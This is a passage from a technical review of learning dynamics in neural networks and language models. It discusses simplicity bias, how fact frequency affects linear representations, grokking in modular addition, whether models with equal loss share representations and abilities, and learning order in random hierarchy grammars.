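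$$w_k(t) \approx \varepsilon\, e^{s_k t}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the small starting size of the weights for pattern $k$, and $s_k$ is the strength of the correlation between that pattern in the input and the correct output. (In mathematical terms, the strengths are the singular values of the input–output correlation matrix.)

Suppose one pattern has a strength of 2 and another a strength of 1, and the weights for both start at 0.001. At time 3.5, the weights for the stronger pattern reach 1, while those for the weaker pattern have reached only about 0.03. The network has then learned most of the stronger pattern and almost none of the weaker one. Its loss falls, stays nearly level while the weaker pattern's weights grow but are still too small to affect it much, and then falls again.

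Strength depends partly on frequency. If every item in the training data has its own separate answer, an item that appears twice as often has twice the strength. But items can also share part of their answers. For example, a network might have to list the properties of four equally common animals: a canary, a robin, a salmon and a sunfish. The two birds share the property of flying, the two fish share the property of swimming, and each animal also has one property of its own. The patterns that separate birds from fish are then 1.7 times as strong as those that separate one bird from the other, so the network learns the general distinction first, even though the animals are equally common.

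Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend this analysis to a much wider range of networks. A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads downhill, like the top of a mountain pass. Training slows near a saddle, so the loss curve has a plateau there. They prove that if a narrow network has a point where the gradient is zero, a wider network of the same design also has one where it computes the same function. These points in the wider network are usually saddles. A simple solution here is one that needs few units, where a unit is a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head. A wide network can therefore plateau near a solution that needs only one unit, start using a second, plateau again, and so on.

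Something that needs fewer units is not necessarily more concrete. A single direction in a network's activity might separate computer code from prose, while a list of irregular plurals might take up many directions. Simplicity bias therefore predicts the order that the staged account expects only where the more concrete things also need fewer units.

It is also unclear how much of this carries over to language models. Zhang and colleagues work out the dynamics in detail for two-layer networks that start with small weights. Differences in the data separate the steps in their linear networks, but in a simplified form of attention the random starting weights of the units separate them, so the plateaus do not simply reflect the structure of the data. They also note that the same architecture can learn smoothly if it starts from different weights. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*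 (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves a related result for deeper networks, but only for the moment when training leaves its starting point near zero. The best escape route favours one direction in the deeper layers. In layer $\ell$, this direction is stronger than any other by a factor of at least $\ell^{1/4}$, a minimum that reaches only 2 by the sixteenth layer.

Ease can matter even when frequency and usefulness are equal. The experiments in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) used artificial and image data in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the answer perfectly. The networks relied only on the simple one. Scrambling the complex features did not affect the networks' performance, while scrambling the simple feature reduced it to about chance.

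### How often a fact must occur

Facts allow a more direct test of frequency, because researchers can count how often each one appears in the training data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, did this for 24 kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city or the instrument a musician plays. For each kind, they looked for a formula that could stand in for the model's own way of retrieving the answer:

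$$\mathbf{o} \approx W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ is the vector for the subject, such as "Miles Davis", in a middle layer, and $\mathbf{o}$ is the final vector from which the model predicts "trumpet". The researchers estimated $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ from eight examples. They then used the formula to edit the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would predict "guitar" instead. If such edits usually work, the model represents the relation linearly.

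This is a modest kind of abstraction, because one formula works for many musicians, not just the famous ones. If the frequency account is right, the formula should start to work once the model has seen enough examples, regardless of the model's loss.

Merullo and colleagues counted how often each subject appeared near its object in about 2 trillion tokens of training text, and examined eight checkpoints of the OLMo models. For OLMo 7B, the edits worked more than 90% of the time, on average, for relations whose pairs had appeared together at least 1,000 times in training. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and about 4,000 for OLMo 1B. The edits' success correlated with these joint counts at 0.82, more strongly than with counts of the subject or the object alone.

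The stage of training made little difference. The earliest checkpoint had seen 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the total, and already had good linear representations of the most common relations. If mentions are spread evenly through the data, a pair needs about 49,000 appearances over the whole run to reach the threshold of 1,000 by that checkpoint, while a pair with only 1,000 appearances reaches it at the very end. Two relations with the same logical form can therefore become linear at opposite ends of training, at very different losses, so loss is a poor guide to how abstractly a model represents facts of this kind.

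However, Merullo and colleagues did not manipulate the frequencies, so something else about common relations could be responsible. For example, writers may state the largest city of a country in more uniform ways than the constellation of a star. Model size also seems to matter, since OLMo 1B needed four times as many examples as OLMo 7B. But three models are too few to establish a trend.

A model can know facts without representing them in this way, so the threshold applies to this kind of representation and not to knowledge in general. The names of stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. With five examples in its prompt, OLMo 7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time, but the edits worked only 44% of the time.

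### Lower loss from the same features

In the explanations so far, loss falls because a model learns something new. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* describes how loss could also fall because a model represents the same features more cleanly. This would give Lambert's idea of growing reliability a physical basis.

A model needs many more features than its vectors have entries, so it stores them in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. When one feature is active, it slightly activates others whose directions overlap with it, and this interference makes the predictions less accurate. In a space with $m$ dimensions, the average squared overlap between two random directions is $1/m$, so doubling a model's width halves this overlap. Liu argues that interference accounts for a part of the loss that also falls as $1/m$. A wider model could therefore have a lower loss than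 a narrower one even with the same features.

Liu adds two further parts. Layers that do similar work average out each other's errors, which gives a part that falls with the number of layers $\ell$. Limited training gives a part that falls with training time $\tau$:

$$L = E + A\,m^{-1} + B\,\ell^{-1} + C\,\tau^{-1/3}$$

Here $E$ is the irreducible loss, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are constants. To test the formula, Liu fitted the exponents to about 200 of the Chinchilla data points that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered. The fit gave 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth, both consistent with 1. The theory had left open whether the depth exponent would be 1 or 3, and the fit supports 1. The exponent for the amount of data, which stands in for training time, was 0.30 ± 0.01, a little below the predicted 1/3. The width exponent is close to what interference would produce, but an exponent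 alone cannot show that wide and narrow models have the same features.

Width and depth stay fixed during training, so they can explain why one model has a lower loss than another but not why a single model's loss keeps falling. The third part of the loss matters for that. A model uses a function called softmax to turn its final scores into probabilities. The right token gets a probability close to 1 only if its score is far above the others, and the gradient gets weaker as the probability rises. The loss can then keep falling slowly long after the model ranks the right token first. Raising that token's probability from 0.9 to 0.99, for example, lowers the loss by about 0.14 bits without changing the model's first choice. Halving this part of the loss takes eight times as much training.

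Simple sharpening can explain only so much. The corrections that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted barely lowered the loss of finished models, so those models were not just uniformly underconfident. They might still be underconfident in some contexts and overconfident in others. But a model may need new features to distinguish those contexts, in which case the improvement would not come from sharpening alone.

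Liu also disagrees with Michaud and colleagues about where the power laws come from. He accepts that frequencies in the data can produce them in linear models with a squared-error loss, which learn features one after another. For language models, he argues that the exponents come from the architecture and from the next token often being nearly certain, and do not depend on power laws in the data. In *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025), Beren Millidge instead treats scaling laws as mainly a property of the data, provided the architecture is flexible enough, though he describes himself as "pretty uncertain". The close fit that Cagnetta and colleagues obtained from the statistics of language favours an explanation based on the data.

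If Liu is right, a smooth power law is not evidence that a model learns progressively rarer skills, let alone more abstract ones. He does not dismiss the loss claim altogether, however, and suggests there may be a critical loss at which a model writes coherently for long enough to learn reasoning and to correct itself.

### Where frequency and abstraction pull apart

Choosing between the two accounts requires cases in which something abstract is common or something concrete is rare. The spelling of an unusual surname is concrete but seldom useful, while a verb's agreement with a subject several words back depends on grammatical structure but comes up very often. A model should learn the surname's spelling first if the order claim is right. If the frequency account is right, it should learn agreement first unless agreement is much harder to find.

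Seeing a model learn the parts of a composite skill before the whole does little to distinguish the two accounts, because both predict that order. If a model adds three-digit numbers by adding single digits, every long sum also uses single-digit addition, so the simpler skill is always at least as common. A better experiment would remove the separate examples of single-digit addition from the training text but keep the long sums. If the quanta are independent, the model should learn the long sums about as early as before. A delay would suggest that learning them depends on single-digit addition.

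The rule for regular plurals applies to thousands of nouns, so a model can use it much more often than it can use a memorised plural such as "lanterns". Frequency alone therefore predicts that the model learns the rule first. But gradient descent may find a few memorised plurals more easily, and ease would then predict that the model learns those first. An advocate of this view could explain either result afterwards, so the view predicts the order only if researchers decide how to measure ease before they look at the results.

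The cleanest test is to change the frequencies. Researchers can train the same model on several mixtures of text that differ only in how often one abstract skill is useful, or write an artificial language and set the frequency of each level of abstraction. If the model learns the skill earlier as it becomes more common, and eventually learns it before less abstract ones, the claim that models learn less abstract skills first is wrong as a general rule. If the model still learns it after them, however common it is, frequency cannot be the whole explanation, and the remaining candidates are ease and dependence on simpler skills.

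## The view that loss does not settle what a model represents

On both the staged account and the frequency account, a fall in loss is a sign that a model has learned something. On a third view, loss is a poor guide to a model's representations. They can change while the loss stays level, and two models with equal loss can represent the same text differently. Much of the evidence for this view comes from small networks and artificial data, while the main replies rest on evidence from language models trained on ordinary text.

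### A network that changes while its loss stands still

In 2022, Power and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network most language models use, on several algorithmic tasks. The networks soon got every training example right but did badly on new ones. Long afterwards, their accuracy on new examples often rose sharply. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside such a network during the wait. Their task was addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, so the answer is 126 − 113 = 13. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums (about 3,830) and tested it on the rest.

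The finished network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ has the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Call the angles of the two numbers $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$. The network stores their sines and cosines, and combines them with identities from school trigonometry such as

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta.$$

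It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is correct. On a single circle, the best wrong answer would score almost as high, with a cosine of 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which all peak at the right answer and tend to cancel elsewhere. Deleting everything except these five frequencies from the network's output reduced the loss by 70%, while deleting any one of the five raised it considerably.

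Once Nanda and colleagues knew the network's final method, they could look for traces of it earlier in training. They computed a restricted loss using only the five frequencies, and an excluded loss on the training examples with those frequencies removed. Memorised answers spread over all frequencies, so removing five should barely change the loss of a network that memorises, but greatly increase the loss of one that uses the circles.

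| Phase | Passes through the data | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat and high | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | near zero | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

The general method thus formed over about 8,000 passes in which neither the training loss nor the test loss moved. When the test loss dropped, the method was already in place and the network was removing the memorised answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as one from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". The change increases abstraction in the sense of generality across cases, because one procedure replaces thousands of separate answers.

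Branwen had expected something similar when he wrote that a network might switch fairly suddenly from memorised sums to a general procedure. Here the output changed suddenly, but the procedure developed gradually. Weight decay, not the loss, made the network switch. It shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, and without it or another such restraint the researchers' networks did not grok. The general procedure needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do, so weight decay favours it even when both give the same training loss.

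Later work supports this explanation. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Varma and colleagues described grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit that differ in efficiency. They used this account to correctly predict two new effects: ungrokking, in which a network falls back on memorising, and semi-grokking, in which it generalises only in part. The survey also reports that researchers can produce or prevent grokking by controlling the size of the starting weights, and that grokking also occurs outside algorithmic tasks.

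The network in the grokking experiment saw the same few thousand sums up to 40,000 times, whereas a language model usually sees each text once or a few times. A model cannot reach near-zero loss on text it has never seen by memorising it. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared and both fell sharply together. Grokking is therefore strong evidence against inferring abstraction from training loss when a network repeats its data, but weaker evidence against the staged account, which concerns loss on held-out or fresh text.

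Something like grokking could still happen on a small part of a language model's training data. A model may fit the sums in its corpus long before it fits the corpus as a whole, and a later change in how it does those sums would hardly affect the average loss. To detect the change, researchers would need a measure like the restricted loss, which Nanda and colleagues could define only after reverse-engineering the trained network.

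Even among general solutions, the loss does not show which method a model has learned. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that transformers learn one of two algorithms for modular addition. The "Clock" algorithm resembles the way people read a clock, and the "Pizza" algorithm is less familiar. Both arrange the numbers in circles and solve the task, so neither is obviously more abstract. A supporter of the staged account could accept this finding, since the account requires only that the two algorithms be equally abstract.

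### Equal loss on artificial text

A better test would be to look for models that have equal held-out loss but differ in how abstract their representations are. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, looked for such models by training on text they generated themselves. One of their sources was a random grammar that builds each sentence as a tree. Because they knew the grammar, they could calculate the correct probability of every token and therefore the irreducible loss, which was 3.196. They could also generate unlimited new text, so the models did not need to memorise it.

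The models learned to fill in hidden tokens. Liu and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the models' vectors to identify the grammatical symbol at a given position in the sentence's parse tree. This task comes close to testing abstraction in the linguist's sense, since these symbols never appear in the text and a model has to infer them.

| Model | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
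| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The first two rows are transformers with 235 million parameters and the same architecture. In the adversarial case, training included an extra objective designed to make the vectors less useful for such tasks without changing the loss. The lookup table, a hypothetical model whose vectors are the correct probabilities for every position, has the lowest possible loss but the worst results.

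The adversarial model's loss is slightly higher than the ordinary model's (3.206 against 3.204), and its excess over the floor is a quarter larger (0.010 against 0.008). But a slightly higher loss cannot be the general explanation for poor results, because the lookup table also does poorly and has no excess loss at all. The table may contain much of the same information in a form that a linear classifier cannot use. That would strengthen the point, because the question is how a model represents a text, not just what one could work out from its output.

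The other comparisons are more relevant to practice, because nobody deliberately trains a language model to have bad representations. When the researchers kept training a model after its loss had levelled off, its accuracy on these tasks continued to rise. Larger models also did better than smaller ones at almost the same loss, by 6.9 percentage points on text from the grammar, 4.5 points on text from a second artificial source, and 2.0 points on text generated by OPT, a family of open language models from Meta.

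Liu and colleagues explain these differences by how flat the loss surface is around a model's weights. Small changes to the weights raise the loss much less at a flat minimum than at a sharp one. They measured a sharpness of 8.0 for the ordinary model and 19.3 for the adversarial one. They also prove, under certain assumptions, that training moves towards flatter minima after reaching the lowest loss. Even a perfect predictor can't predict text with certainty, so each batch still shifts the weights a little, and on average these shifts move them slightly towards flatter regions. The proof covers plain gradient descent on random batches, but the experiments used AdamW, a more elaborate optimiser.

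Liu and colleagues illustrate the link between flatness and good representations with balanced sentences of brackets, which have equal numbers of left and right brackets. One bracket is hidden, and the network must predict it. In "((())_", there are three left brackets and two right ones, so the hidden bracket must be a right one. A network can solve this by counting, which takes two neurons. It can also combine many random neurons in a way that happens to give the right answer for every balanced sentence. Both solutions have zero loss, but Liu and colleagues prove that the flattest solution is one with the counting features. A network with these features can almost certainly learn from a few examples to count how many more there are of one bracket than the other in unbalanced sentences. There is no such guarantee for a network with the random neurons.

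The experiments show that models with equal loss can have different representations. They provide weaker evidence about how often this happens in real language models, because the differences were clearest in models whose loss was very close to the lowest possible. For ordinary text, nobody knows exactly what the lowest possible loss is, and language models probably have much more left to learn than the models in these experiments did.

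### Equal loss in larger language models

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NITP*, provide a case much closer to practice. They trained language models on a large mixture of English, Chinese, code and mathematics. For each ordinary model, they trained a second one with the same architecture, on the same number of tokens, but with an extra term in its objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \lambda\left(1 - \cos\big(P(h_t),\, z_{t+1}\big)\right)$$

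Here $h_t$ is the model's final vector at position $t$, $P$ is a small additional network, $z_{t+1}$ is the vector that an early layer of the same model gives to the next token, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the new term. If the next token is "bank", an ordinary model has to predict only that token, while a model trained with the new term also has to predict a vector that depends on whether the word means a riverbank or a savings bank.

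The extra term is there because next-token prediction constrains the final vector only loosely. The loss depends mainly on how well the vector matches the right token compared with a few likely alternatives. Moving the vector in other directions mostly changes the probabilities of tokens that were already very unlikely, so training does little to control that movement. Zhang and colleagues saw that under ordinary training the vectors crowded into fewer and fewer directions.

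Held-out loss was measured on the Pile, a public collection of mainly English text. Two of the models in the table are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

| Model | Loss, ordinary | Loss, extra term | Average test score, ordinary | Average test score, extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, mixture of experts | 2.006 | 2.006 | 31.4 | 33.5 |
| 9 billion, mixture of experts | 1.841 | 1.840 | 40.3 | 42.9 |
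| 3 billion, standard | 1.884 | 1.882 | 37.2 | 38.5 |

The improvement in the first row is about a quarter of the difference between the two ordinary mixture-of-experts models. The larger model's loss was 0.165 nats lower than the smaller model's, whereas the extra term improved the smaller model's scores without lowering its loss.

In a second test, Zhang and colleagues averaged the final vectors of each sentence in the 3-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Without training the model further, they used these averages on 25 tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the extra term, the average score rose from 39.24 to 41.56, and scores improved on 23 of the 25 tasks. This is good evidence that the extra term helps the model represent meaning in a more usable form.

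The losses may not be equal on every kind of text, however. Loss on the Pile does not measure how well the models predict Chinese, and the 9-billion-parameter model's largest gain, 6.4 points, was on a test of Chinese reading comprehension. But it also gained 5.7 points on MMLU-Pro, a difficult English test of knowledge and reasoning, so a difference in Chinese ability alone is unlikely to explain the results. The experiment also has a more basic limit, because the second model had a different training objective. It shows what can happen when developers change the objective, but not whether two models trained in the ordinary way would differ as much at equal loss.

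### Same output, different organisation

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley criticise the belief that representations get better as models get larger. They propose that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network handles one underlying idea in several disconnected, redundant pieces, and entangled if things that should be independent influence each other. For instance, a language model might have one mechanism for adding prices and another for adding ages, each mixed up with unrelated habits of style. It could add both correctly without having a single representation of addition.

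If this happens in language models, it is a serious problem for the claim that lower loss means more abstract representations. A model could keep lowering its loss by adding more fragments, and its predictions would look increasingly like those of a model with the general idea. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues that two networks may be indistinguishable on the usual data but behave differently after an intervention that changes part of them. Held-out loss on the usual data would not distinguish such networks.

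The direct evidence comes from small networks that produce images. Pairs of these networks give the same output but differ greatly in internal organisation, so a network's output does not determine its organisation. This finding does not readily extend to language models. A general rule is of little use to a network that only has to reproduce an image. A language model constantly processes new sentences and has limited capacity for special cases, so it benefits more from reusing a rule. Gradient descent with weight decay can also reduce fragmentation, as it did when the modular-addition network replaced thousands of memorised answers with one method. How fractured large language models are is an open empirical question that cannot be settled by studying image networks.

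### Different sizes, same loss, same abilities

The main reply to this view is that models with the same loss usually have similar abilities. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, keeping the corpus, tokenizer and architecture the same. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested each one on 12 sets of questions, from quizzes to mathematics problems.

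The scores of all three models fell on the same curve when plotted against loss. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly got about the same score if their losses were equal. The result held for 28 further models, which had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Each was a separate, complete training run, so the pattern does not depend on comparing unfinished checkpoints. Published figures for Meta's LLaMA models also fitted this pattern, except early in the training of the largest one.

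Du and colleagues report correlations between loss and score as strong as −0.99, but loss falls and scores rise over almost any successful training run, so the two would correlate strongly even if they had little to do with each other. The curve shared by models of different sizes is much better evidence, because if size had an important effect of its own, the 32-billion-parameter model should have scored differently from the 1.5-billion-parameter model at the same loss.

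Scores improved from the start on eight of the 12 tests. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Those four were MMLU and C-Eval, which are collections of exam questions in English and Chinese respectively, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. This is the most direct support for the loss claim, though researchers dispute whether such thresholds depend on the scoring method.

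It is less clear that the threshold marks a level of abstraction. Du and colleagues suggest that the four late tests are simply harder. Mathematics problems require several steps of reasoning, but the exams also require broad factual knowledge, which a model could acquire without moving up Branwen's levels. Du and colleagues also acknowledge that the figure of 2.2 applies only to their corpus and tokenizer.

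Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, looked at individual predictions as well as test scores. They used checkpoints of six OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same data with the same tokenizer. For each token in a sample of held-out text, they checked whether the model's perplexity, another way of expressing the loss, was still falling, had settled or was rising. When they plotted these trends against overall perplexity, the curves for different model sizes largely overlapped.

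The tokens that had settled after a tenth of training were mostly function words and punctuation. Tokens that had settled by then in the 1.3-billion-parameter model had also settled in larger ones, but the smaller models were still improving on many tokens that had settled in the largest. On 74 multiple-choice tasks, perplexity again predicted performance well regardless of model size. Xia and colleagues conclude that models of different sizes learn the same things in the same order, and that perplexity is a combined measure of how much they have learned.

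They also searched for text to which a small model would assign a higher probability than a large one. Corrupting real text did not work, because the larger models were better even at predicting random tokens. They succeeded by generating text from the difference between two models' probabilities, choosing tokens to which the 125-million-parameter model assigned a higher probability than the 30-billion-parameter model did. The results were grammatical but made little sense, such as "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great". The probability that the 1.3-billion-parameter model assigned to such text also rose early in training but later fell, while the smallest model's never fell.

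This fits the staged account fairly well. The small model had mastered grammar but got no further, while the larger ones also learned which grammatical sentences are plausible. But the result also weakens the claim that perplexity predicts everything, because the models' behaviour followed their overall perplexity less closely on this specially generated text than on other generated text. Models with the same overall perplexity can therefore still differ on passages chosen to separate them.

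### The same model from different random seeds

Researchers can also test the loss claim by repeating a training run with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the data. If a run's representations depended heavily on chance, researchers could not infer much about them from the loss. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They trained probes to recover seven kinds of linguistic information from the models' vectors, including parts of speech, the grammatical links between words, the names of people and places, and the topic of a text.

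With a few exceptions, the probes at each size improved at about the same time and reached similar scores in all ten runs. Most linguistic information became available between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of 143,000. The curves for different sizes also had nearly the same shape, with an average correlation of 0.99. Two runs of the largest model went wrong and ended with lower test scores. Their loss had spiked suddenly, so in this case the problem was partly visible in the loss.

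The final probes offer some support for the idea that larger models mainly get better at encoding meaning. Models of all sizes encoded grammatical information about equally efficiently, but those with more than 100 million parameters encoded semantic information, such as names and sentiment, 5 to 10 percentage points more efficiently than smaller models did, on the researchers' measure.

However, the runs did not give the same answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between seeds settled at about 0.5. On a test with four equally common answers, two models agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, so a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on about 62%. Two runs could therefore have the same average score and still differ on more than a third of the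 questions.

The probes also measure how much information the vectors contain, not how the network organises it. A network with one clean representation of plural nouns and a network with five overlapping ones might get the same probe score. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the directions the probes used only between consecutive checkpoints of the same run. Their results make it unlikely that chance determines when basic linguistic information appears, but they do not rule out the kind of hidden disorder that Kumar and colleagues propose.

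### When equal loss means equal ability

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different comparisons. Du and colleagues and Xia and colleagues varied model size and length of training while keeping nearly everything else the same, and models with equal loss had roughly equal test scores. Zhang and colleagues changed the objective while keeping model size and the amount of data the same, and the scores differed.

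A plausible explanation is that models with the same corpus, tokenizer, architecture and objective follow nearly the same path through training, and the loss indicates how far along it they are. Similarly, children's height predicts their vocabulary fairly well because both increase with age. But height does not measure vocabulary, and a child with unusual schooling or an unusual diet would break the pattern. A new objective or corpus could likewise break the relationship between a language model's loss and how abstract its representations are.

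There is some direct evidence about the other conditions. Du and colleagues cite work by Shin and colleagues, who found that when the corpus changes, a model with lower perplexity is not always better at learning from examples in its prompt. They also cite studies by Tay and colleagues, in which models with different architectures had the same loss but performed differently after further training on a task. Merullo and colleagues' results on facts also suggest that the corpus matters, because how often a relation appeared in the corpus largely determined when a model came to represent that relation linearly.

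The studies seem to disagree outright only about the effect of model size. Liu and colleagues found that larger models had better representations at equal loss, while Du and colleagues found no effect of size. The most likely reason is that Liu and colleagues' models were closer to the irreducible loss, the lowest loss any model could reach. Near that point, the loss has almost stopped falling, so it no longer reflects improvements in the representations. Du and colleagues point out that large language models are generally far from the irreducible loss, and that their own study tested models with prompts, without training them further on each task. If future models come much closer to the irreducible loss, loss may become a worse guide to their abilities than it is now.

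Within these limits, the loss claim is reasonably well supported for abilities. A developer who trains several sizes of the same model on the same data can use the loss to predict many test scores. The claim is much weaker for representations, because the large comparisons mostly measured the models' answers. The shared order of learning also doesn't show that models move from the concrete to the abstract. All the OPT models trained on the same text, so each regularity was equally common for all of them. The frequency account therefore also predicts that they should learn in the same order.

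## Learning order in artificial languages whose levels are known

In ordinary text, whether one regularity is more abstract than another depends on which proxy for abstraction a researcher chooses. Some researchers avoid this problem by writing a small grammar and training networks on the strings it generates. Its hidden symbols are arranged in levels, so "more abstract" means higher in the tree. Researchers can also calculate the lowest possible loss and check whether a network's vectors encode the hidden symbols, as Liu and colleagues did.

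### The random hierarchy model

Much of this work uses the random hierarchy model, a family of grammars introduced in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023). Each symbol has $m$ rules, each of which replaces it with a particular sequence of $s$ symbols from the level below. To generate a string, one starts with a single symbol at the top, applies one of its rules at random, and does the same for each new symbol, for $L$ rounds in total. The network receives only the resulting string of $s^L$ tokens. The researchers choose the rules themselves at random, but no two symbols share an expansion, so every group of $s$ tokens has only one possible parent.

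In a toy grammar with $s = 2$ and $m = 2$, the top symbol might become "A B" or "B C", A might become "x y" or "z x", and B might become "y y" or "x z". Expanding "A B" can then give the string "x y x z". The pairs "x y" and "z x" both stand for A, so swapping one for the other always gives another valid string. Cagnetta and colleagues call such pairs synonyms.

A network can find groups of synonyms from correlations. Because "x y" and "z x" both come from A, the same things appear around each of them equally often. Once the network has grouped the synonyms, it can treat A and B as tokens and look for synonyms among pairs of them.

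With too few examples, chance fluctuations hide these similarities. Cagnetta and colleagues worked out how many a network needs for a classification task, in which it reads a string and has to name the top symbol, one of $n_c$ classes. Let $v$ be the number of symbols at each level. How often a group of tokens occurs varies between classes by a relative amount of about $(m^L/mv)^{-1/2}$. With $P$ training strings, chance alone produces relative fluctuations of about $(P/n_c m v)^{-1/2}$. Setting the two equal gives

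$$P^* \approx n_c\, m^L.$$

Deep convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring tokens into larger and larger groups, needed about this many examples in the experiments. The researchers then changed the grammar so that every group of tokens was equally common in every class. The same networks then did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. This is good evidence that the networks had been finding the hidden symbols through correlations.

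### Deep and shallow networks

Cagnetta and colleagues conjectured that shallow networks need far more data than deep ones. With $m = 8$, $s = 2$ and $L = 3$, each string has eight tokens. The number of examples needed should grow as $m^L$ for a deep network, which gives $8^3 = 512$, and as $m^{s^L}$ for a shallow one, which gives $8^8$, or about 16.8 million. If there are eight classes, 16.8 million is also the total number of possible strings, so a shallow network would have to see a large part of the language. These figures are based on growth rates and are not exact requirements. For example, multiplying by the number of classes raises the estimate for the deep network to 4,096.

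Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) have since proved the half of the conjecture about deep networks, in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*. Under mild conditions on the grammar, a convolutional network with $L$ layers can learn it from about $m^{(1+o(1))L}$ examples, where the $o(1)$ term shrinks towards zero as the problem grows. The half about shallow networks is still a conjecture, supported by experiments.

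The proof is weaker evidence about the order of learning because it applies to a procedure that trains the layers one at a time, starting with the one that receives the tokens. This procedure imposes an order from low to high, whereas language model training updates all layers at every step.

The classification experiments did not show such an order either. Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms at each of three levels and measured how much the network's internal activity changed. The network became insensitive to swaps at all three levels at the same training-set size. This is probably because the label sits at the top of the tree, so the lowest groups are furthest from it and hardest to find. A network with enough data to find those also has enough to find the groups above them. Whether a network learns simple things from less data than abstract ones therefore depends on what it has to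 predict, not only on whether the data is hierarchical.

### Why predicting tokens favours the lower levels

A language model predicts tokens, which are at the bottom of the tree. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, explain how this changes the order. The correlation between a group of tokens and the token to be predicted passes through the rules that connect them. Each rule the network has not yet worked out averages over $m$ choices, which multiplies the amount of data needed by $m$. To learn the hidden symbols at level $\ell$, counting from the bottom, a network needs about

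$$P_\ell \approx v\, m^{\ell+2}$$

strings. With $m = 8$ and $v = 32$, that is about 16,000 strings for the first level and 131,000 for the second. Each further level takes eight times as much data. Cagnetta and Wyart developed this staged picture in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024), and networks trained to predict tokens have followed it in experiments.

This is the clearest theoretical support for the claim that models learn less abstract things first. But the delay in the formula comes from the weakness of the signal, and Korchinski and colleagues show that most of the delay disappears when a network is trained to predict hidden symbols it has already inferred instead of tokens. Once the network has learned the first level, it can learn the second by predicting first-level symbols from each other, and these are as close together in the tree as the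 tokens were at the previous step. The network then needs only about $v m^3$ strings, up to logarithmic factors, to learn all the hidden levels below the top, regardless of how many there are.

Korchinski and colleagues prove this for a clustering algorithm, assuming that different hidden symbols are easy enough to tell apart. In their tests, the amount of data needed grew as $m^{3.1}$ for the clustering algorithm and $m^{2.9}$ for a neural network. Higher levels still depend on lower ones, but they no longer require more data. Predicting tokens is therefore part of the reason that models otherwise need more data to learn the more abstract levels.

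### What a transformer computes at each step

Strings from the random hierarchy model all have the same tree shape, but real sentences do not. "I saw him with the binoculars" has two possible trees, depending on who has the binoculars. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) allows for this by letting each symbol expand into either two or three others. The grammar has three levels, with eight symbols per level. Each symbol has two rules that expand it into two symbols and 16 that expand it into three, and sentences are between 8 and 27 tokens long.

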